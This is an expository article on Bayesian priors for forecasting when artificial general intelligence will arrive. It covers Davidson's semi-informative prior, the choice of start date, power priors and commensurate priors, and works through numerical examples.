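# Regime-switching, change-point and hierarchical Bayesian priors for forecasting when a technology arrives

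## Arrival forecasts, hazards and the semi-informative prior

An arrival forecast is a probability distribution over the date on which a technology will first exist. People have made many such forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), using many definitions of it. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives a workable definition of AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for the same money or less.

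Most accounts date the effort to build AGI from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth. Progress was slow for several decades and then fast for a few years. A forecaster who takes the outside view relies on long-run records and comparable cases instead of a theory of how AGI will be built, and must decide how much weight to give the slow decades relative to the fast years. When a record's behaviour changes partway through, statisticians can start the record later, discount old data, estimate the date of the break, let the process switch back and forth between states, or treat different eras as draws from a common population. All of these methods modify a simpler model in which the chance of success never changes.

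### Hazard, prior, likelihood and posterior

The hazard is the probability that the technology arrives in the next period, given that it has not arrived yet. If the period is a year and the hazard is a fixed number p, the chance that n years pass without an arrival is (1 − p)^n. The chance of 64 years without an arrival is about one in 850 if p is 1/10, 81% if p is 1/300, and 94% if p is 1/1000.

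Nobody knows p, so a Bayesian forecaster spreads belief over its possible values. The spread held before looking at the record is the prior. The probability of the record under each value of p is the likelihood, here (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, then rescaling so the total is one, gives the posterior. As the three percentages above show, sixty-four failures nearly rule out a hazard of 1/10 but barely distinguish 1/300 from 1/1000. A forecaster who began evenly split between those two would end with 46% on 1/300 and 54% on 1/1000.

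The forecast for the coming year is E(p), the average of p over the posterior. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), Epoch AI's visual guide to the report, distinguishes E(p) from p itself, since the two are easy to confuse. In the model, p is fixed, while E(p) is a belief about p that drops a little with every year of failure.

### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer starts from a uniform prior, under which p is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51. Apply that to a technology that has failed to arrive n times. The posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, and its average is

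E(p) = 1/(n + 2).

One way to read the 2 is as a pair of virtual observations, one success and one failure, that came before the real record.

Between 1956 and 2020 there are 64 failed years, so the chance of AGI in the 65th is 1/66. The chance of no AGI in that year is 65/66. If that year fails too, the next has a 66/67 chance of failing, and so on. Over the sixteen years to 2036 the factors cancel in a chain and leave 65/81, or 0.80. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. (Davidson prints the product with one more factor, ending at 81/82, which rounds to the same answer.)

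Davidson rejects the forecast from Laplace's rule because the rule starts out too optimistic. It puts the chance of success at 1/2 before any trial has failed, so in 1956 it would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects do not succeed that reliably, and this was already well known in 1956. The initial optimism still inflates the forecast made in 2020, because under Laplace's rule the sixty-four failures since Dartmouth are the only reason for doubt. Correcting it therefore also lowers the probability of AGI by 2036.

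Another problem is that the forecast depends on the length chosen for a trial. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% if a trial lasts two years instead of one, and 99% if it lasts a month, although nothing about AI differs between the calculations.

### The semi-informative prior

Davidson's replacement keeps the arithmetic and changes the starting point. The uniform prior belongs to a family called beta distributions, which have two parameters that act as counts of virtual successes and virtual failures. Updating is easy: each real failure adds one to the second count. He described the family by two other numbers that are easier to have opinions about. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes, v, sets how quickly failure wears that chance down, with fewer meaning faster. The counts are then v virtual successes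 and v(N − 1) virtual failures, and after n real failures the average is

E(p) = v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, v = 1.

In the denominator, N + n/v, N reflects the forecaster's initial doubt and n/v the doubt added by the observed failures. With v = 1, a forecaster who started at a probability of 1/10 and has seen ten failures has the same beliefs as one who started at 1/20 and has seen none, so both will respond identically to new evidence.

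The effect of v depends on the length of the record. If the hazard starts at 1/100, a hundred failures lower it to 1/1100 with v = 0.1, to 1/200 with v = 1, and only to 1/110 with v = 10. Davidson thought the hazard fell much too fast with v = 0.1, because the first fifty failures alone take it to 1/600, though fifty years without success are not very surprising to someone who expected a 1% chance each year. He thought it fell too slowly with v = 10, because a century of failure has only about a 37% chance on that expectation and should push the hazard below 1/110. He settled on values between 0.5 and 1, mostly using 1, and presented this choice as a judgment about what reaction feels reasonable. As v grows without limit, the forecaster becomes certain of p from the outset, and no number of failures changes the estimate.

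Setting v = 1 also makes the sums short. The chance that the next trial fails is (N + n − 1)/(N + n), the following one (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and over h further years the chain cancels to

chance of no arrival in h more years = (N + n − 1)/(N + n + h − 1).

With N = 300, n = 64 and h = 16, this is 363/379, or 95.8%, which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's guide gives 4% as the best-guess first-trial probability, but that figure is the result of this calculation. The first-trial probability used here is 1/300, or about 0.33%.

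With n = 0 and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the same formula gives a 25% chance of success within a century of effort and a 50% chance within 299 years. The distribution has a very long tail, with about a 3% chance that AGI takes more than ten thousand years.

| First-trial probability | Hazard for the next year after 64 failures (v = 1) | Chance of AGI by 2036 (v = 1) | Chance of AGI by 2036 (v = 0.5) |
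|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace when v = 1) | 1/66 | 20% | 11% |
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 12% | 8.0% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1064 | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The forecasts in the table depend almost entirely on the first-trial probability. Davidson based his on the records of other ambitious projects and favoured a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, but he called each of the supporting arguments "fairly weak" and thought a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. The sixty-four failures matter a great deal to someone who started at 1/2, but they lower a starting hazard of 1/300 only to 1/364. Davidson concluded that failure so far is poor grounds for dismissing AGI in the near term, because a forecast much below 5% requires having expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

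The slicing problem also disappears if the forecaster picks the first-trial probability to match a belief about a stretch of time, such as a 10% chance of arrival in the first twenty years. Using monthly trials then means a smaller first-trial probability, which cancels the effect of having more trials.

### The 2021 forecast

To get from the 4.2% to a final estimate, Davidson averaged over several versions of the model, including some that count trials in researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years, and gave some weight to AGI being impossible. He updated the weights by multiplying each prior by the likelihood of no AGI by 2020, so versions that expected AGI before then lost weight.

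For example, a forecaster might put equal weight on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, all with v = 1. The chances of 64 years passing without AGI are then 12%, 61% and 94%. Updating on those 64 years changes the weights to about 7%, 36% and 56%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal. A forecaster with several models therefore learns more from failure than any one of them would suggest, mostly by shifting weight away from the most optimistic one.

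His central estimate, published in March 2021, was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with a range from 1% to 18% for inputs he found plausible. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%. He added that the near-term estimate was probably too high, because the systems of 2020 were clearly some way short of AGI and the model could not account for that. Conditioning on no AGI by 2025, a crude correction, lowered the 8% to 4.6%. The field has changed since then, and the estimates are now interesting mainly for how he derived them.

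### Whether a "first trial" means anything

AI research does not consist of discrete annual trials. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* accepted parts of the model but denied that a "first trial" is "a clear-cut thing", let alone one with a sensible probability or any bearing on whether later trials succeed. The commenter concluded that the prior is "useless", not even semi-informative.

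Part of this is plainly right, since the model puts its highest hazard in 1957, when nobody could have built AGI. Davidson agreed, and tested what happens when AGI needs several independent achievements, each with its own prior. This pushes the early hazard towards zero and raises the later hazard. With the chance of success in the first century held at 25%, the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. When the achievements had to happen in strict order, the hazards after fifty years were within a factor of about two of those in the simple model.

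These results depend on not knowing how many steps remain. With Laplace's prior on each step, knowing that three independent steps are still undone cuts the probability of arrival by 2036 from 20% to 0.8%. A forecaster who has such knowledge should use it, but this kind of prior deliberately leaves out knowledge about the state of AI.

His more basic reply was that the trials are dispensable. The model implies a probability for each year being the year of arrival, and with v = 1 that probability is

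P(n) = (N − 1)/[(N + n − 2)(N + n − 1)].

This is a beta-geometric distribution. A forecaster can adopt it directly as a distribution over how long AGI will take, with a median of N − 1 years, without mentioning trials. 1/N is then only the probability that AGI arrives in the first year. He then argued that any other curve expressing similar ignorance, with the same beliefs about difficulty and about how to update on failure, would change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two.

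The reply works against the complaint that the trials are fictional, but less well against the complaint that the number has no sensible value. He conceded that without the trials the choice of a beta-geometric curve is "unmotivated", and that his argument about other curves is not watertight. The median reading helps by making N something people can at least argue about, but it does not supply evidence about AGI in particular. The prior is a disciplined way to turn a vague opinion about difficulty into a date, but it does not provide the opinion.

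### Non-arrival evidence and progress indicators

Davidson framed the exercise with a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956 and receives a yearly note with the inputs to AI research (years, researchers, computing power) and the fact that AGI does not exist yet. Davidson asked what that person should believe in 2021. The notes leave out everything the field has achieved. He listed this as one weakness of his approach and remarked that some people consider those achievements the most important evidence.

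Non-arrival evidence is the single fact that AGI has not been built by a given date, whereas a progress indicator is a measured series with a rate of improvement, such as benchmark scores or the length of task that an AI system can complete. For some questions an indicator is clearly the better guide. Davidson's example was the number of transistors on a chip, which rose steadily enough that a person could extrapolate it to a threshold without using a prior like his.

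Sixty-four years without arrival give 64 identical observations. They cannot show that the hazard rose in a particular year, because an unbroken run of failures always fits a lower hazard better than a higher one. Any belief that the hazard rose has to come from outside this record. Without such a belief, E(p) in the calendar-year model can only fall as failures accumulate.

Counting 2021 to 2025 as five more failures lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 in the N = 300 model from 4.2% to 2.9%. Over roughly the same period, nearly all other forecasters moved the other way. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, report that expert forecasts shifted over five years from mid-century towards the near term. Prediction markets and models based on computing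 power now centre on the 2030s. In the largest recent survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey one year before. These methods use different definitions from one another and from Davidson, so their dates are not comparable, but they have all moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues add that the field has no resolved forecasts to check any of the methods against.

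The forecasts differ because the 2.9% comes only from the passing of five years without AGI, while the other forecasters also considered what happened during those years. Davidson never offered his number as an all-things-considered view. In the versions of his model that count researchers or computing power, trials accumulate faster when those inputs boom, but these versions still don't account for what the inputs achieved.

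The remaining question is how much weight to give old, slow years once progress has sped up. The choice matters much more for one kind of data than the other. For non-arrival evidence, its effect is limited because E(p) can never exceed 1/N. A forecaster who starts at 1/300 and discards all 64 failures only raises the hazard from 1/364 back to 1/300.

With a progress indicator there is no such ceiling. Suppose a series rose by one point a year for sixty years and by ten points a year for the last four, with a hundred points still to go. At the average rate over the whole record, about 1.6 points a year, the goal is 64 years away. At the recent rate, it is ten years away. The two forecasts differ only in how much weight they give the first sixty years.

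## Choosing a start date as a fixed break

The simplest way to stop slow decades from dominating a forecast is to start the record later. The semi-informative prior allows this through its regime start-time. Failure to build AGI before that date doesn't count as evidence about later years. Moving the start-time forward from 1956 turns the prior into a regime model with two eras and a single break, at a date the forecaster fixes in advance.

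Suppose a failures came before the break and b after it, and the hazards in the two eras were p₁ and p₂. The likelihood of the whole record is then (1 − p₁)^a (1 − p₂)^b. If the forecaster's beliefs about the two hazards are independent, the early failures change only the belief about p₁, and the forecast for next year depends on p₂ alone:

E(p₂) = 1/(N + b/v).

If the two hazards are equal, every failure counts and the average is 1/(N + (a + b)/v). A forecaster who fixes a start date is therefore choosing between two extremes, treating the old hazard as identical to the new one or as having no bearing on it. Even starting in 1956 involves this choice, since it discards every earlier year.

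### Five candidate dates

Davidson compared 1956 with one later date and three earlier ones. He chose 2000 because that was roughly when a billion dollars could first buy a machine with the computing power of a human brain, which he took to be 10^15 operations per second. 1945 marks the first digital computer, and 1650 marks the philosophers who first tried to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. 5000 BC represents the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. The forecasts below are for AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, with v = 1. Each column after the first uses a different first-trial probability.

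| Start date | 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

Starting in 2000 instead of 1956 removes 44 failures. With v = 1 the hazard depends only on the sum N + n, so the effect of removing them depends on how large 44 is relative to N. With a starting probability of 1/50, the forecast rises from 12% to 19%. At 1/300 it rises only from 4.2% to 4.8%, and at 1/1000 the two forecasts round to the same figure. The start date matters much more under Laplace's rule, where N is 2 and the forecast is 7% with a start in 1800, 20% with 1956 and 43% with 2000.

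Every forecast in the last row is about 0.2%, but these forecasts rest on some seven thousand failed years, each counted as heavily as a year of modern research. Epoch AI's guide identifies this as the case where a constant hazard is hardest to accept, since it makes AGI as likely in any ancient year as in a present one. Davidson corrected the calculation by counting ancient years as fractions of a modern one, in proportion to population, economic growth or technological progress. Depending on the measure, this gave the equivalent of 139 to 220 failed modern years before 1956, and a forecast of about 3% at a first-trial probability of 1/300.

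When v = 1, each failure has the same effect on the forecast as adding 1 to N, where 1/N is the first-trial probability. A forecaster who starts in 5000 BC at 1/100 and counts 139 failures before Dartmouth therefore has exactly the same beliefs as one who starts in 1956 at 1/239, so a dispute about an early start date amounts to a dispute about the first-trial probability. Similarly, dropping the 44 failures before 2000 is equivalent to keeping them and lowering N from 300 to 256. A forecaster with N = 30 can't make the same adjustment, because lowering N by 44 would make it negative.

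### The same calculation at the end of 2026

Suppose 2026 ends without AGI. A record that starts in 1956 then holds 70 failures, and one that starts in 2012 holds 14. With v = 1, the chance of arrival in the ten years to the end of 2036 is

10/(N + n + 9).

The year 2012 is only an illustration. Many people date the current run of progress in deep learning from about then, but Davidson did not use it, and the failures alone give no reason to prefer it to any other year. Moving the start to 2017 would raise the forecast at N = 300 only from 3.10% to 3.14%. The fourth column below gives the extreme case, in which the forecaster discards all 70 failures and restarts from the first-trial probability.

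| First-trial probability | Start in 1956 | Start in 2012 | All failures discarded | Largest possible gain in the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 16.9% | 2.40 times |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% | 9.2% | 1.70 times |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 1.23 times |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.07 times |

At Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300, discarding 56 of the 70 years adds half a percentage point to the 2.6% forecast. Keeping the 1956 start and raising the first-trial probability to 1/50 adds about five points. Separately, the two changes multiply the forecast by about 1.2 and 2.9, but together they multiply it by 5.2, because past failures lower the forecast by a larger factor when the first-trial probability is higher.

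### What conditioning on 2025 does

These figures are lower than the ones for 2020 in the first table, although the target year is the same. The six additional years of failure explain very little of the difference.

Davidson counted most of those years in advance when he conditioned on no AGI by 2025, a judgment that has since proved correct. This cut his central estimate from 8.0% to 4.6%.

In the calendar-year model, most of the drop comes from having fewer years left before the deadline. The chance of arrival within h years is h/(N + n + h − 1), where n + h is the number of years from the start date to the deadline. Each year, n rises by one and h falls by one, so the denominator stays the same and the chance falls in proportion to the years left. At N = 300, five more years take the forecast from 16/379 to 11/379, while the hazard barely changes, from 1/364 to 1/369. If the deadline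 had also been five years later, leaving sixteen years, the chance would have been 4.17% instead of 4.22%.

Davidson's central estimate fell further, to 58% of its earlier value, compared with 69% for the calendar-year model. The extra fall comes from the other versions in his average, which count researchers or computing power, and from the shift of weight between versions.

A later start date cannot undo the drop, because the years from 2021 to 2025 fall inside any regime anyone would propose. With a 2000 start and N = 300, the forecast for 2036 falls from 4.8% to 3.3% over those five years. Discarding every failure up to the end of 2025 would raise it only to 3.5%.

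A forecaster who thinks AGI is not imminent can build that judgment into the model by conditioning on later years. A forecaster who concludes from current systems that AGI is close has no equivalent adjustment and has to change N or use a different model.

### The ceiling on forgetting

Forgetting failures can at most restore the hazard to its starting value, 1/N. For a forecaster who has counted n failures, that multiplies the hazard by

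1 + n/(vN).

With v = 1 this is (N + n)/N, which for N = 300 and n = 70 is 370/300, or 1.23. Halving the number of virtual successes makes each failure count double and raises the ratio to 1.47. Even the larger ratio is a small correction compared with the uncertainty in N.

Counting old failures limits how high an optimist's forecast can go. With all 70 counted and v = 1, the ten-year forecast stays below 12.5% however high the first-trial probability. Nobody who starts the count in 1956 with v = 1 can therefore reach the 13.7% in the table, which assumes a 2012 start and a first-trial probability of 1/50. For a forecaster at 1/50, the start date matters enough to justify arguing about whether the 1960s count, but at 1/300 it makes little difference.

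Neither group gets a short timeline this way. A forecaster who discards all 70 failures still needs a first-trial probability of 1/11 for even odds of AGI within ten years, and Davidson found anything above 1/50 difficult to justify. With a 2012 start, 14 failures remain, and even Laplace's rule, which gives a 1/2 chance of success in the first year, reaches only 40% within ten years. The prediction markets in the RAND review centre on the 2030s, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 doesn't give a forecast that early with any start date.

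So a short timeline has to come from a higher prior hazard or from progress indicators. Resetting the failures but keeping N = 300 is also odd. Davidson chose that figure for a field at its founding, assuming that an ambitious field has about a 25% chance of reaching its central aim in its first hundred years. Reusing it from 2012 treats that year's researchers as if they were starting where the Dartmouth group did, with no computers, methods or results inherited from the intervening decades. Someone who believes a new regime began in 2012 probably also believes AGI was nearer by then, and should start the new regime at a higher hazard.

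The hard part is estimating how much higher the hazard is after the break. The usual reason for believing in a break is that progress indicators show AI systems began to improve faster. That evidence is more useful for setting the hazard than for picking the date, so a forecaster who uses it only to pick the date leaves out the more useful part.

The ceiling is higher when failures accumulate faster than one a year. In the versions of the model that count researchers, Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, so a fast-growing field has several trials a year. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 in these versions raised his central figure for 2036 from 8% to 10%, and his high-end figure from 15% to 25%. To hedge between the dates, he gave a late start 15% of the initial weight in his final central estimate and 80% in his high-end estimate.

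### Whether earlier failures are uninformative

Davidson defined the start-time as the date before which failure "tells us very little" about later success, but the formula gives earlier failures no weight. Whether this difference matters depends on why the earlier attempts failed.

The formula is exactly right in one case, when AGI was out of reach before some date no matter how easy it would later turn out to be. Failure before that date was then certain, so it is not evidence about how hard AGI is. Davidson's brain-computing argument has this form. In its strictest version, developers need to run a brain-sized system for at least two weeks to debug it, which takes about 10^21 operations, and AGI was impossible until someone used that much computing power on an AI system. The largest training run of 2020 used roughly 300 times as much, so the relevant record by then was very short.

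The argument depends on the claim that AGI cannot run on less computing power than a brain, but he called the biological hypotheses highly speculative and did not literally believe any of them. The date also depends on what counts as the start of the regime. A billion dollars would have bought the necessary computing power in 2000, but the largest training run as late as 2020 cost only about $4.6 million. If the regime starts when AI developers use that much computing power, not when a rich buyer could have paid for it, 2000 is too early.

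A weaker case for a later start date is that nobody could have built AGI in the first years after Dartmouth, because so much other work had to come first. Davidson suggested that a forecaster who gives the field no chance in its first ten years could start in 1966. He admitted that this is not fully satisfactory, since the chance would have risen gradually rather than jumped from zero in 1966. At N = 300, starting in 1966 raises his 2020 forecast from 4.2% to 4.3%.

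The objection to both is that the two eras share a goal. Some of the reasons AGI was hard in 1980 are presumably reasons it is hard now, so a forecaster who once thought it might be easy learned something from those decades that still applies after 2012. Assuming independent hazards for the two eras rules out any such carryover.

To estimate the effect of ignoring failures before 2012, suppose the hazard after 2012, p, is exactly ten times the hazard before it. Each earlier failure then counts as about a tenth of a later one, because (1 − p/10)^56 is close to (1 − p)^5.6 when p is small. The 56 failures between 1956 and 2012 count as 5.6, which raises the total at the end of 2026 from 14 to 19.6. This lowers the ten-year forecast from 3.1% to 3.0% at N = 300 and from 13.7% to 12.7% at N = 50.

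## Discounting old evidence with power priors

Counting each failure before 2012 as a tenth of a later one is a compromise between keeping the early record and dropping it. The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen (2000) set out in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, is the general form of this compromise. Their main examples were clinical trials and animal studies, where researchers often have data from an earlier, similar experiment that they want to use but don't fully trust.

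Let θ be the unknown quantity, such as a hazard or a rate of progress. Let D₀ be the old data, L(θ | D₀) their likelihood, and π₀(θ) the prior before any data. The power prior is

π(θ | D₀, a0) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^a0 × π₀(θ), with a0 between 0 and 1.

The new data then enter through Bayes' rule at full strength. When the discount exponent a0 is 1, the old data count as much as the new, and when it is 0 they drop out, leaving π₀ as the prior.

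### Failures and rates under the same discount

For non-arrival evidence the arithmetic is short. The likelihood of a old failures is (1 − p)^a, and raising it to the exponent gives (1 − p)^(a0·a), which is the likelihood of a0·a failures. With b new failures, the hazard for next year is

E(p) = 1/(N + (a0·a + b)/v).

An exponent of 0.5 turns 44 old failures into 22, and it discounts successes the same way. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* describes a children's trial that borrows from an adult one. There, an exponent of 0.5 adds half of the adult responders and half of the non-responders to the children's virtual counts.

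A late start date is therefore a power prior with a0 = 0, and an early one has a0 = 1. At the end of 2020, the record contained 44 failures from before 2000 and 20 from after. The middle columns of the table give the resulting chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with v = 1.

| Discount exponent | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 300 | Years to the goal in the measured series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 11.9% | 4.8% | 10 |
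| 0.1 | 17.9% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 22 |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 10.2% | 4.5% | 49 |
| 1 | 12.4% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 64 |

The last column applies the same exponents to the invented progress indicator from the first section, which rose one point a year for sixty years and ten points a year for the last four, with a hundred points still to go. For normally distributed data, Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, give the estimate as a weighted average, in which a0 multiplies the weight of the old observations. If every year's reading is equally noisy, the estimated rate is

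(4 × 10 + a0 × 60 × 1)/(4 + a0 × 60).

Even at an exponent of 0.1, the sixty slow years count as six, which still outweighs the four fast years and doubles the time to the goal. For the failures, an exponent of 0.1 hardly differs from discarding them, because the effect of discarding them is bounded. A forecaster who accepts a rough exponent for non-arrival evidence therefore can't reuse it for a progress indicator without checking how many old observations it applies to.

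### Davidson's weights for ancient years

Davidson applied this kind of discount to the nearly 7,000 failures between 5000 BC and 1956, although he based it on an argument about technological progress. He gave each year a weight, scaled so that the weights for 1956 to 2020 averaged one, and added them up.

He tried three measures for the weights. Using population assumes that twice as many people should make twice as much progress. Growth in world output is a better indicator of technology, but it is harder to measure for ancient times. The third was growth in French output per person, a stand-in for technological progress in the leading countries, which he thought was the most relevant measure but the least certain. The last four columns below give the chance of AGI by 2036 for different first-trial probabilities, as of the end of 2020 with v = 1.

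| Weight for years before 1956 | Failures counted before 1956 | 1/2 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 168 | 6.4% | 4.6% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| By economic growth | 220 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| By technological progress | 139 | 7.3% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| None | 0 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |

These are power priors with a separate exponent for each year. Ibrahim and Chen similarly allow separate exponents when there are several old studies. Only the sum of the weights affects the forecast, so the population version is equivalent to one exponent of about 0.024 on every year before 1956, and the other two are equivalent to 0.032 and 0.020. The largest of these exponents is more than one and a half times the smallest, but the forecasts at 1/300 differ by less than half a percentage point.

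The weights came from outside the failure record and rest on the assumption that the chance of arrival in a year is proportional to that year's progress. A forecaster could apply the same assumption to the years since 1956, this time using progress in AI. If an indicator the forecaster trusts rose a tenth as fast before 2012 as after, the failures before 2012 get an exponent of 0.1. The failure model then makes some use of the evidence for a faster era, though the ceiling on forgetting still applies.

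### Setting the exponent by judgement

Chen and Ibrahim called the choice of a0 "one of the most difficult and elusive issues" with the method, since the old data typically hold little information about how much weight they deserve. They offered a guide value calculated from how much the true quantity varies between studies, so the forecaster has to judge the variance between eras instead.

Ibrahim and Chen recommended repeating the analysis with several exponents, including some that give the old data little weight and some that give them a lot, rather than relying on one. The table above is a check of that sort. At N = 300, varying the exponent from 0 to 1 moves the forecast by only half a point. For the measured series, the forecasts range from ten years to sixty-four, so the answer depends heavily on the exponent.

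### Estimating the exponent from the data

The alternative is to treat a0 as unknown and give it a prior, so that agreement between the old and new data determines how much to borrow. Ibrahim and Chen proposed a beta prior for a0 and multiplied it by the discounted likelihood and π₀(θ).

In their own example, the average of a0 after seeing the data depended heavily on its prior. They analysed a trial of the drug AZT in 183 patients, using an earlier trial with 823 patients as the old data. With a prior on a0 centred on 0.5, the average of a0 after seeing both trials was 0.02, and tighter priors with the same centre raised it only to 0.13. Getting an average of 0.53 required a prior centred on 0.99. The 95% interval for the treatment effect excluded zero only in that last analysis. They regarded the intervals as fairly robust to moderate changes in the prior, but the conclusion about the drug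 changed between the extremes.

Duan (2005), in *A Modified Bayesian Power Prior Approach with Applications in Water Quality Evaluation*, traced the problem to how the prior is constructed. With normal or yes-or-no data, the estimated exponent tends to be near zero however well the old and new data agree. The probability of any one long record is tiny, and raising it to a small power brings it close to one, so the method favors small exponents. The estimate also changes if the analyst multiplies the old likelihood by a constant, for instance by recording the number of successes instead of their order. Such a constant carries no information about θ and should have no effect. Branson, Spiegelhalter and Neuenschwander (2009), in *A note on the power prior*, also showed that the standard way of estimating a0 is inappropriate, and recommended a modified power prior or a different method.

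The modification divides by a normalising constant,

c(a0) = ∫ L(θ | D₀)^a0 π₀(θ) dθ,

so that for every value of a0 the prior on θ is a proper distribution with total probability one. Different exponents then compete only on how well they predict the new data. A constant multiplying the old likelihood appears in both the numerator and c(a0), and cancels.

For the failure record with v = 1, the integral is easy. The constant is c(a0) = (N − 1)/(N − 1 + a0·a), and the probability of b new failures, given a0, is

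(N − 1 + a0·a)/(N − 1 + a0·a + b).

With N = 100 and the 44 and 20 failures of 2020, this is 83% at a0 = 0 and 88% at a0 = 1. If the exponent a0 has a uniform prior, with a mean of 0.5, the 20 recent failures raise the mean to 0.504. (Leaving out the constant would lower it to 0.474.) Estimating a0 this way gives a forecast of 10.2% for 2036, the same as fixing it at 0.5.

The expression also increases with a0 for all values of N, a and b. Giving old failures more weight always makes new failures more probable, so a run without an arrival never gives a reason to discount its early part. Some statisticians skip the prior on a0 and pick the value that makes the new data most probable. When the data contain no arrival, this value is always 1, even if the early researchers had no chance of success.

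### Why agreement teaches so little

*Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) proves that the normalised version does not settle on full pooling, however closely the old and new data agree. In its example, two trials compared the same pair of drugs for a bowel infection and found log risk ratios of 0.15 and 0.16, each with a standard error of 0.06. Even so, the posterior for the exponent stayed close to its uniform prior.

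They then worked out the best possible case, in which the two estimates match exactly and the new study is infinitely precise. A beta prior on a0 with parameters p and q then becomes a beta distribution with parameters p + 1/2 and q. For a uniform prior, this means the average exponent rises from 0.5 to at most 0.6. They explain that the relevant sample size is the number of data sets, so two studies give only one comparison, however many patients each has. A forecaster who estimates a0 from the history of AI, which has one slow era and one fast one, also has only one comparison.

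In *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) extended the result to a wide class of regression models. They also proved that if the old and new estimates differ by any fixed amount, however small, the estimated exponent goes to zero as both samples grow. They report an earlier proof, by Ye and colleagues in 2022, that the most probable value of a0 is close to one when the two data sets practically agree. The findings are compatible because, in the best case of Pawel and colleagues, the uniform prior becomes a curve that peaks at exactly one but is so broad that much of its weight lies far below one.

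Together these results mean that the method reacts too little to conflict between old and new data when samples are small, and too much when they are very large. Pawel and colleagues considered old and new estimates three standard errors apart, with perfect recent data, and found that the posterior for the exponent a0 was only slightly peaked around 0.1. With thousands of benchmark readings from each era, a0 would fall close to zero over a difference in rates too small to change any forecast.

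The invented series lies between these cases. Suppose its yearly changes scatter around the underlying rate with a standard deviation of five points. The old rate has a standard error of about 0.65, and the new one, estimated from four years, has one of 2.5. With a uniform prior on the exponent, its posterior peaks at about 0.006, which puts the goal 11 years away. But half of the posterior lies above 0.05, which puts the goal at least 16 years away, and a quarter lies above 0.22, which puts it at least 32 years away. The tenfold difference in speed lowers the exponent, which no run of failures could do, but four noisy years are too few to show by how much.

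Pawel and colleagues suggest fixing a0 from outside knowledge, using a prior that puts most of its weight on large values, or choosing the value that best fits the new data, which does permit full pooling. Shen and colleagues propose a more systematic method. The analyst states the largest tolerable discrepancy between the old and new data, and a numerical search finds the beta prior that best balances borrowing when the data agree against limiting it when they differ by that much. These priors are often far from uniform. The method helps organise the judgement, but a forecaster must still decide how different two eras of AI research can be before data from the old one stop counting.

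### Commensurate and robust mixture priors

Another problem with a fixed exponent is that doubling the length of the old record doubles its influence, even if the forecaster has learned nothing about how similar the eras are. Commensurate priors avoid this by giving each era its own parameter. The new rate θ follows a normal distribution centred on the old rate θ₀, with a spread that describes how far rates might shift between eras. *Bayesian Analysis of Generalized Linear Models with Historical Data* (2026), a software package manual, documents both power priors and commensurate priors, and attributes commensurate priors to Hobbs and colleagues (2011).

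If a forecaster expects a shift of about three points a year between eras, in either direction, the slow decades in the invented series amount to a prior for the new rate centred on 1, with a standard deviation of just over 3. Combining this prior with the four fast years gives a rate of 6.4 points and a goal 16 years away, the same as a power prior with an exponent of 0.044. Another thousand slow years would hardly change the answer, because they would make θ₀ more precise but leave the expected shift at three points. With a fixed exponent of 0.044, they would overwhelm the recent data. For a record with sixty slow years and four fast ones, the commensurate version seems the better tool, provided the forecaster can defend the size of the shift.

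A robust mixture prior switches more sharply between keeping and discarding the old data. It puts some weight on a prior built from the old data and the rest on a vague one, and Bayes' rule then moves the weight towards whichever component predicted the new data better. In the invented series, if the old rate starts with 90% of the weight and a vague prior with a standard deviation of ten points has the other 10%, the four fast years cut the weight on the old rate to 11%. The forecast then has two humps, a large one about 11 years away and a small one about 64 years away. The size of the switch depends on how vague the second component is, because a very wide prior spreads its probability over so many rates that it gives little to any of them.

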